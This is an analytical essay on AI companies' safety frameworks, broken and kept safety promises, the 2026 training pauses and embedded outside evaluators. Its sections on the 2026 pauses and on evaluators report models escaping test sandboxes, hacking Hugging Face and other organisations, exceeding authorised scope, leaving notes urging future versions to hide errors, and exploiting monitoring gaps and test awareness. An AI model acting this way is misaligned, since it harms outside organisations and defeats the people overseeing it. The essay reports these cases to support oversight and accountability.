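OpenAI (2023) announced its framework in a document written for that summit, and explained that it had avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because models can become much more capable without becoming much larger. OpenAI therefore clearly knew of the idea. But it already had a joint board with Microsoft that approved the release of models above a certain capability and had reviewed GPT-4. It might have written a framework without Anthropic's example, perhaps later or with weaker conditions.

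Google DeepMind announced its framework four days before governments and companies unveiled safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. It said the framework followed the emerging approach of "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's term.

The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* said that several companies were already using the approach. Officials had taken up their practice and were pressing other companies to adopt it, so imitation and government pressure were not entirely separate causes of its spread.

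The Seoul commitments extended this pressure to many more companies. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments added little for the early adopters, and OpenAI said they were in line with steps it had already taken.

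Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty still hadn't published a framework, including the Chinese signatories MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai. That leaves twelve, the same number as on METR's list, so every company with a framework seems to have signed the Seoul commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, the year of the deadline.

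The timing suggests that Anthropic's example mattered most for its two closest rivals, and that the Seoul pledge did more to bring in the others. The pledge was voluntary, and eight companies published nothing despite it and Anthropic's example.

Since then, laws have made imitation even harder to detect. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI now has one document for its legal duties and uses its Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including where it goes further than the law.

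These laws may still be the most important way Anthropic's example reached other companies. Karnofsky has the impression from policy discussions that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do. But he doesn't think any government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions. So far they have mostly required companies to have a framework, with a lot of freedom over what to put in it.

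### What did the followers copy?

METR compared the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025:

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | None |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
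| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Companies most often left out thorough testing and conditions for halting development, which could delay them the most. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had all promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't control, yet METR found no conditions for halting development in their frameworks.

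Some companies also weakened the wording. xAI's framework lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Cohere's deals mainly with harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* argued that the commitments in the first version of Google DeepMind's framework were less firm than those of other developers. Stelling and colleagues found the commitments in the twelve frameworks so vague that outsiders would often struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

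The followers weakened some parts of the approach but expanded others. By its third version, Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation by AI and models that pursue the wrong goals. METR lists neither among the main risks in Anthropic's policy at the time.

Karnofsky answers the complaint about vagueness by arguing that a framework can change what a company does without being ironclad. If a company has publicly named a safeguard as necessary, its leaders will be embarrassed to miss the target, and staff can use the target to get help from busy colleagues. He says Anthropic's classifiers got built this way. But by his account, many people at Anthropic care about reducing risk. He thinks that if a company with little interest in safety promises to pause just to look good, the promise probably has little or no effect. The race to the top most needs to change companies like that.

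### Is the top high enough?

Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that Anthropic's own standard is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, then even if the strategy brought every rival up to that standard, every company would still have inadequate safeguards. The framework scores give him some support, since even the highest, Anthropic's, was only about a third of the maximum.

Karnofsky aims to reduce the risk at the margin, and never expected frameworks alone to make it very low. He rejects the view that developers must either become dramatically safer or face almost certain disaster. The two sides probably differ most on this point. If each additional safeguard removes some danger, bringing xAI up to Anthropic's level would be well worth doing. But it would achieve very little, and wouldn't make up for a faster race, if safeguards prevent the worst outcomes only above a level nobody has reached.

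Anthropic concedes that one company can raise the standard only so far. It cites a RAND report that found the security needed against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Amodei now wants legislation as well as a race to the top.

### Weakening can spread too

A company that others imitate can also lead them to lower their standards. After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use this as an excuse to weaken their own. Those companies might not adopt the extra reporting that Anthropic had introduced to compensate.

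Karnofsky replies that no frontier developer would have paused for long on its own, so abandoning the pledge gave up little. He also thinks waiting until the last moment to abandon it would have sent a worse signal. But if he is right, the companies were copying a promise that none of them would have kept, so the spread of pause pledges was never much of a success for the race to the top.

A careless rival can also lower a careful company's standards. Williams and Freund trace how this became part of Anthropic's policy. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Under the second version, it could consider weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In the 2026 version, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguard if the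 cost is comparable.

### What would count as evidence?

To show that a rival improved because of Anthropic's example, it isn't enough that the rival acted later. Better evidence would include:

- Internal emails or minutes in which the rival's staff give Anthropic's practice, or the recruits they lost over it, as a reason for the change. Musk's lawsuit brought out messages of this kind about OpenAI's founding.
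- A change that cost the rival money or time when no government was asking for it.
- Earlier adoption by companies that compete with Anthropic for staff than by other companies under the same laws.
- Outside tests showing that the rival's models or conduct improved, as well as its documents.

The frameworks provide a little evidence that Anthropic influenced its rivals. OpenAI's remark about the name shows that it knew of the idea, and Anthropic's closest rivals adopted frameworks before other companies did. But the British government was asking for safety policies at the time, and nobody has shown that the frameworks made the rivals' models safer.

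Classifiers that block help with biological weapons would be a better test, because they cost money to run and outsiders can measure how well they work. In May 2025, Anthropic activated safeguards that include these classifiers. A researcher could find out when each rival introduced its own, what the law required at the time, and how much harder the rival's models then became to misuse.

Soon after Anthropic made a pledge on embedded evaluators, OpenAI pledged to match it. This is the clearest case so far of one company publicly following another, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has delivered the full employee-like access it promised.

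## Have companies kept their safety promises under competition?

AI companies have only partly kept several safety promises, including the promise to give evaluators employee-like access. Since 2023, OpenAI, Google and xAI have each failed to keep a safety promise, and OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten others to require less. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped training runs and held back models, which slowed them down in a close race.

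### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It called this problem "superalignment" and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Keeping the promise would leave OpenAI with fewer chips for training its next models and running ChatGPT.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to receiving its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The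 company said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups.

Outsiders had no figures to check any of this against, and the wording of the promise would have made checking hard even if they had. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It then had to give the team 20 units, or 5 a year for four years. If OpenAI later had 1,000 units a year, the team's 5 would be half of one per cent. A reader who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power would have expected 200 a year. So the team could have received a tiny share even if OpenAI had fully kept its promise, which Fortune reported it did not.

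### A clause about careless rivals

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the new version, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

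OpenAI's reason was that a safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, and 90 of them already get it from a rival's unguarded model. If OpenAI dropped its safeguard, it would help only the other 10, instead of the 100 it would have helped without the rival. The safeguard inconveniences the same number of honest customers in either case.

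But the third condition gets easier to meet as the rival becomes less safe. If the careless model helps 99 of the 100, OpenAI can remove its safeguard and add almost nothing to the total. The fourth condition provides some protection, since two companies that each have to stay safer than the other can't push each other to weaken their safeguards. A third company without such a rule could still lead both to weaken theirs most of the way to its own level.

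In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that gives it grounds to do less on safety if a rival acts recklessly. This weakened its earlier promise but didn't break it. OpenAI isn't known to have used the clause, and because it promised to say so if it did, its silence is some evidence that it hasn't.

### Late and missing safety reports

The promises that companies most openly broke in 2025 were among the easiest to keep. In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other developers promised the White House that they would publish reports on the abilities, limits and risks of significant new models. These reports, called model cards or system cards, let outsiders see which dangers a company tested for and what it found.

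Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, available in March 2025 without a model card. It published a short one about three weeks later, which outside experts complained contained little about dangerous capabilities. Google justified the delay by calling the March release "experimental", but people were already using the model, and Google had chosen that label itself.

In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model wasn't at the frontier and so didn't need a separate one. xAI published a draft safety framework in February and gave itself three months to finish it, but didn't publish the final version until August. By then it had already released Grok 4, in July, with evaluation results missing.

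Outsiders could catch these lapses because the release dates and the publication dates were both public. Writing a report takes staff time and perhaps a few weeks, which is very little compared with pausing a training run. If a company misses such a deadline when a rival is about to launch, outsiders have reason to doubt that it will keep promises that would delay it by months. Google and OpenAI each argued that the model in question fell outside the promise, so whether the promise applied depended on the company's own definition of "experimental" or "frontier".

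### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Keeping this promise would have hurt a company more than keeping any other of its kind, and Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

Under Anthropic's new policy, whether the company must hold back depends on its position in the race. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, an imagined account of a future crisis at the company, quotes the real policy's appendix. The appendix says that if Anthropic is ahead, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk or has lost its lead.

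Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the newest models.

Anthropic's pledge now requires it to delay for no longer than its lead, so a two-month lead would require at most two months of delay. If Anthropic is level with OpenAI, as public measures of capability suggested in November 2026, the pledge requires no delay. That follows from Anthropic's reasoning, because a company with no lead can't slow the field much by stopping. But it means the pledge requires the least delay when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

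Anthropic never publicly invoked the old pledge before dropping it, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it. Dropping it may have been an honest admission that the company would have broken the pledge under competition, or it may have been how the company gave in to that competition. Either way, the public has less to rely on than it did in 2023.

### The restraint of 2026

Later in the year, both companies slowed down anyway. The table gives each company's own account of what set off its decision.

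| When | Company | What set it off | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its next model had dangerous hacking abilities | Some advanced training of models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Unauthorised actions by its own models | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
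| September 2026 | OpenAI | A model that reached the internet during research | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Its researchers' safety concerns | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No release date given |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | No incident | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

#### OpenAI after Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled environment during a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also broke into four services that OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR, which reviewed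 the incident, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents joined the attack.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued.

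OpenAI gained a second reason to stop on 7 August, when it concluded that Astra, its next model, might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards. It let some Astra work continue where that work met new security requirements, and kept "a significant number" of other Astra workloads paused. OpenAI had written those requirements in the weeks after the attack and was still putting them in place. Whether it kept its promise therefore depends on when the safeguards counted as specified, and OpenAI made that judgment itself.

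OpenAI says the security work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't say how much it cost. The only figure it gives is for monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also admits that before the attack it hadn't monitored all the training and research runs in which models used tools.

The pause was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the largest run restarted on 28 August, and AFP reported that customers began to get Astra on 3 September. The public version refused advanced hacking requests, but the rollout began 27 days after OpenAI warned of a possible Critical model.

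#### A second escape

In August, OpenAI wrote that it had designed its new network controls so that no single compromise would allow unauthorised internet access. On 20 September, a research model used one configuration error to get limited internet access. The controls may not yet have covered that run, since OpenAI was still installing them. Either way, the August pause hadn't solved the problem it was partly meant to solve, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

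This time OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They used previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. OpenAI says it fixed these and found no easy way for agents to have reached the internet without its monitors detecting them. Without the 11-day pause, these repairs might not have been made until after another escape.

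Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, after a delay twice as long as the pause.

Outsiders checked some of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had themselves found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

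#### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but halted the rollout in late September because its own researchers were worried. The company said it had to weigh the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

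This is stronger evidence of restraint than either training pause. Customers were waiting, the model was more capable than the one on sale, and OpenAI's own tests found the fault before the public had used it. A bad test result stopped the launch, which is close to how a safety framework should work. But OpenAI gave up only one release. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and it moved on to the next version. By December, Gray Swan's safety tests included a GPT-6.2 Astra.

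#### Anthropic's August pause

Anthropic's first pause got less attention. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company reviewed 141,000 of its evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company then stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic described this mainly as a halt to its riskier training environments, the simulated workplaces and computer systems in which a model practises.

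Anthropic disclosed the pause at the end of August and released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so customers would hardly have noticed the pause. Most of what Anthropic gave up by pausing therefore lay in the future, where outsiders can't measure it. The pause could still have been worthwhile, because training environments shape future models, and a company can make those environments safer while it sells a model it has already trained.

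#### Six weeks and fourteen days

The 30 November announcement was different, because Anthropic said nothing had gone wrong. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Dario Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment. He called the six-week delay "substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

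METR had estimated, from internal data and interviews with staff, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, stopping completely for six weeks would give up as much progress as stopping for 12 weeks in 2025. But smaller research projects continued during the six-week delay, as Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports, and any findings can go into the model when training starts.

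Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one while testing it. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the delay to safeguards that weren't yet strong enough to prevent misuse. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others, including senior leaders, were leaving the teams that build the models to join them.

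The transfers may be the most convincing part. A company that wasn't ready to start a training run in November could describe an ordinary slip in the schedule as caution, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. It is harder to fake the loss of 100 engineers. (Rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption were also going around that weekend. The company hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought the claims overblown.)

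If Anthropic was level with OpenAI, the delay went further than its weakened policy required. That counts against the simplest cynical explanation, that a company drops a promise so it never has to slow down.

The last measure is a trial. When Anthropic trains a model more capable than its predecessors, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help build a more powerful one, so that researchers have time to examine it. In the same essay, Amodei proposed that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

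Competition explains much of the gap between 14 and 90 days, which looks like hypocrisy. If a company trains four such models a year, waiting 14 days each time would keep its newest model from helping with the next for a total of 56 days, compared with 360 if it waited 90 days. The company could still use older models in the meantime, but a rival that didn't wait would have better tools. If Amodei is right about the longer period, though, 14 days is too short to examine a model properly, and the trial will mostly show whether Anthropic can stick to a waiting period at all.

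### Did restraint come before the harm or after it?

Most pauses by AI companies have come after a safety failure. OpenAI's training pauses followed an attack and an escape, and Anthropic's August pause followed the discovery that its models had broken into other organisations. In each case, the company had believed its test environments were secure enough until a model got out.

Two companies acted earlier in the development process. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before release, and Anthropic delayed a model before training it. But both decisions followed a summer of incidents, and by autumn the release of a misbehaving model would have angered the public much more than in June. The August pause is also partly an exception, because evidence about Astra's abilities contributed to it, and a framework is supposed to respond to such evidence.

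A company that reacts to an incident is still better than one that doesn't. But reacting works only if everyone is still able to respond after the accident. Hugging Face could detect the intrusion, and OpenAI could pause and repair its systems. If the first serious failure is irreversible, stopping afterwards won't help.

The incidents also came close together, which made it easier for developers to slow down. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, so for a few months a developer that paused was less likely to look timid or uniquely incompetent. It is unclear how long that will last without new incidents.

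### Did rivals take advantage?

The companies kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. The timing wasn't necessarily opportunistic, since OpenAI didn't announce the pause until a few days later and Anthropic must have planned its launch well before. Anthropic announced two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted the contrast between the company's warnings and its steady release of new models.

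OpenAI has complained that it has to make choices like its September pause without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* also reports OpenAI's claim that it paused despite the competitive disadvantage.

The August pauses show how little the companies knew about each other's plans. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August. Anthropic announced its own about two weeks later, when it had already been pausing for several weeks. The two leading developers were probably slowing down at the same time for similar reasons, but neither could count on the other to do so. In the stag hunt described earlier, a company takes care if it is confident enough that its rival will, but here the company learned only afterwards that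 its rival had been taking care.

The pauses don't seem to have badly hurt OpenAI's competitive position. Its two short pauses totaled 25 days, and in November its newest model was still close to Anthropic's on public measures. Perhaps it would have been further ahead without them, or perhaps Anthropic's own pause cancelled out the difference. This doesn't refute the models of racing that predict heavy losses for a company that slows down alone, because neither company slowed down for long and neither was entirely alone. But a two-week pause evidently didn't ruin anyone, so it is now harder for companies to justify skipping a two-week safeguard by citing competition.

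### Does a stock market listing change the incentives?

Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most any company has ever raised in an initial public offering. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) put its value at the end of that day at about $1.76 trillion. By 28 November, its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion.

Shareholders want growth, so a company that reports to them every quarter may find it harder to turn revenue away. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had already struggled at times to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded Guidelight, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI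 Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Investors evidently don't punish every delay. In the first test, eleven days after the listing, Anthropic told its new shareholders that it would postpone its next model, and the shares closed 15.9% higher. Investors may have approved of the caution, but they may also have been relieved that the delay was only six weeks, that Anthropic denied there had been an incident, or that the price had stopped falling. One day's trading can't show which of these reasons mattered, let alone how shareholders would react to a six-month delay while OpenAI kept selling.

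The timing also suited Anthropic. New models came out ten days before the listing, and news of the delay came after it. Pretraining had been due to start in November, so the company may already have been considering a delay when it sold the shares. The public record doesn't show when Amodei decided.

A stock market listing could help Anthropic keep its safety promises. With $81 billion in hand, the company is less likely to need a new model to impress the next investor. It also has a stronger reason to describe its safety measures accurately, since a listed company that claims a pause that never happened can face lawsuits for misleading investors. Anthropic told buyers in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody warned them about the cost of caution.

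Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance profit against a stated mission. This protects directors who choose safety over revenue, but it does much less to make them choose it. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike that balance, so members of the public who bear the risk can't.

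Older cases suggest that whether a company is publicly traded matters less than one might expect. Google, which has been listed since 2004, published its Gemini report weeks late, and xAI did worse in 2025 while it was private. OpenAI was also unlisted when it gave its superalignment team too few resources. Private investors and the chance of selling shares later had apparently created enough pressure already.

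### Who can rewrite the promise?

The company that made a safety promise almost always controls whether it is kept. OpenAI decided how much computing power the superalignment team got and whether the team continued to exist. It also wrote the clause about rivals, and it judges whether the four conditions are met. Anthropic replaced its own pledge to pause. Amodei will decide in January whether Anthropic has made enough progress, and he describes the November measures as steps "we hope to formalize over time".

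California's Senate Bill 53 has changed this a little by holding large developers to their published frameworks until they amend them. A developer can still weaken a promise, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any significant change.

The law may not cover the promises people care about most. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy Senate Bill 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. OpenAI has made the same split. The split is defensible, because lawyers would advise companies to promise less if everything in a voluntary policy became enforceable. But a reader who sees an impressive commitment has to check which document it is in to know whether the law covers it.

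The companies' largest promises are also their least specific. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it by giving up human control.

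Both statements may be sincere, but each takes effect only when the company's leaders conclude that their own work has become too dangerous, and few people have more money and reputation riding on the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz says he can't see why Amodei thinks he would notice the danger in time and then stop. A firmer promise would specify in advance which test result triggers it and who outside the company assesses that result. OpenAI came closest to meeting the first condition when it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, disliked the results and cancelled the launch, but it ran the tests itself and decided what counted as failing.

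### The promises nobody notices

These cases are a biased sample, because journalists and watchdogs look for broken promises and companies announce their pauses. When a company quietly delays a model by several days to fix a problem found in testing, the press usually doesn't report it. Anthropic switched on costly protections against biological misuse in May 2025, as its policy required, and that got far less attention than the pledge it later dropped.

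Outsiders can greatly overestimate how often companies break their promises if broken promises get more attention than kept ones. Suppose companies make 100 promises and keep 80. If outsiders hear of one in ten kept promises and six in ten broken ones, they will know of 8 kept and 12 broken. Companies will seem to break 60% of their promises when the true figure is 20%.

Selective disclosure can also work in a company's favour. If a company keeps 80 promises and breaks 20, but advertises only half of those it keeps and hides nine in ten of its failures, outsiders will know of 40 kept and 2 broken. Its failure rate will appear to be about 5% instead of 20%. Google, for example, did not disclose until September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test in May, and it did so after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. Any count of Google's incidents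 made in those four months would have been too low.

One way around the problem is to check every company that made the same promise, whether or not anyone complained. Twenty companies signed the Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework, and ten months after the deadline, twelve of them (60%) had done so. This is the fairest figure available for how often AI companies keep a safety promise, but it comes from one of the least demanding promises they have made.

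## What do outside researchers gain and give up when a company lets them in?

Outsiders find it hard to check whether a company follows its published safety framework, because the training records and monitoring logs that would show this are private. In September 2026, Amodei and then Altman promised to bring embedded evaluators into their companies and let them see some of this material. Embedded evaluators get evidence that testing from outside can't provide, but they agree to limits on what they publish and sometimes on whom they talk to.

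### Why isn't it enough to test the finished model?

Outside evaluators have mostly worked on models that were nearly ready for release. They give a model questions or staged tasks and study its responses. Some have had more than 20 working days for this, and others less than a week. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to be sure the results hold outside the settings the testers chose.

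Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting AI systems that secretly work against their developers, argues that outsiders need to see much more than the finished model. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in every test and act differently after release.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptive. An honest model passes the safety tests 95% of the time, and a deceptive model that can't recognise a test passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to

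(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2%

But if a deceptive model recognises the tests and also passes 95% of the time, the chance stays at 10% and the evaluators learn nothing from the pass.

Training records are harder for a model to fake. They show which answers earned a reward and how behaviour changed between checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers save during training. For example, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If later training suppressed a habit like that without removing its cause, a test of the finished model might find nothing wrong.

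Models can also do harm before anyone outside the company can use them. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed within days of each other in July, one of them the attack on Hugging Face. Both involved models the public couldn't use. Companies also use unreleased models to write code for the next generation, so a model with the wrong goals could hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm".

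Apollo Research accepts that a developer could study its own training runs and knows far more about them than any outsider. But it argues that detecting a scheming model takes skills that product development doesn't, and that one outside group could build up those skills and use them at several developers. The group could also read secret material and publish only its conclusion, making the developer's claims more credible without revealing the secrets. Apollo adds that sharing expertise this way works only if outside review becomes normal among developers. Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust whoever draws the conclusion, so the terms under which evaluators work matter a lot.

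### What terms did the companies offer?

OpenAI tried the idea before either chief executive made a public promise. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The two researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary ten weeks after the work ended.

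Anthropic announced its own arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator:

- The lowest tier does narrow investigations and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
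- The middle tier sees more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact some information.
- The top tier has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. So far only METR has reached it, with a team of six.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will test: that training didn't reward models for subverting their safeguards, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will check whether the safety tests OpenAI runs after training are good enough. It also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results to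 decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Goodfire's work on models' internals is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

METR takes no money from AI companies and lives on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports. (Companies have given it free computing credits in the past.)

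| | OpenAI pilot, July–August | METR at Anthropic, October | OpenAI agreements, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One from METR, one from Redwood | Six from METR | Six from Apollo; no reported numbers for the others |
| Duration | Three weeks | No reported end date | Four months for Apollo |
| What they may see | Internal code and documentation; some technical staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Varies by assessor; for Apollo, code, training data and checkpoints for agreed models, periods and questions, plus approved staff |
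| Control over publication | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions | Anthropic can't veto but can redact narrow categories, and METR can criticise the redactions | OpenAI can redact Apollo's confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |
| Who pays | METR takes no company money; no reported terms for Redwood | METR takes no company money | METR takes no company money; no reported terms for the others |

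### What has access produced so far?

In two short visits, a few outside researchers found problems that OpenAI's and Anthropic's much larger staffs had missed. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and, according to METR, found previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood's later pilot found the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring mentioned earlier, though the two groups hadn't verified OpenAI's reported fixes.

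Access has also let evaluators check the companies' arguments. METR (2025) received non-public evidence, including interviews with staff, when it reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. METR admitted that its methods wouldn't work against a developer that tried to game the review. Anthropic gave METR the full text of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, so METR (2026) could comment on what the company had removed from the public version.

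The most critical review came in May. Anthropic had published a report on the risks of AI systems automating AI research, and METR (2026) said the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its wording, and people's tendency to answer such questions inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR's later estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up made that concern look more serious, and nobody could have made that estimate by testing a finished model.

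The November agreements haven't produced anything comparable yet. Apollo's four months would last until mid-March 2027 even if its team had started on the day of the announcement.

### Who decides what the public can read?

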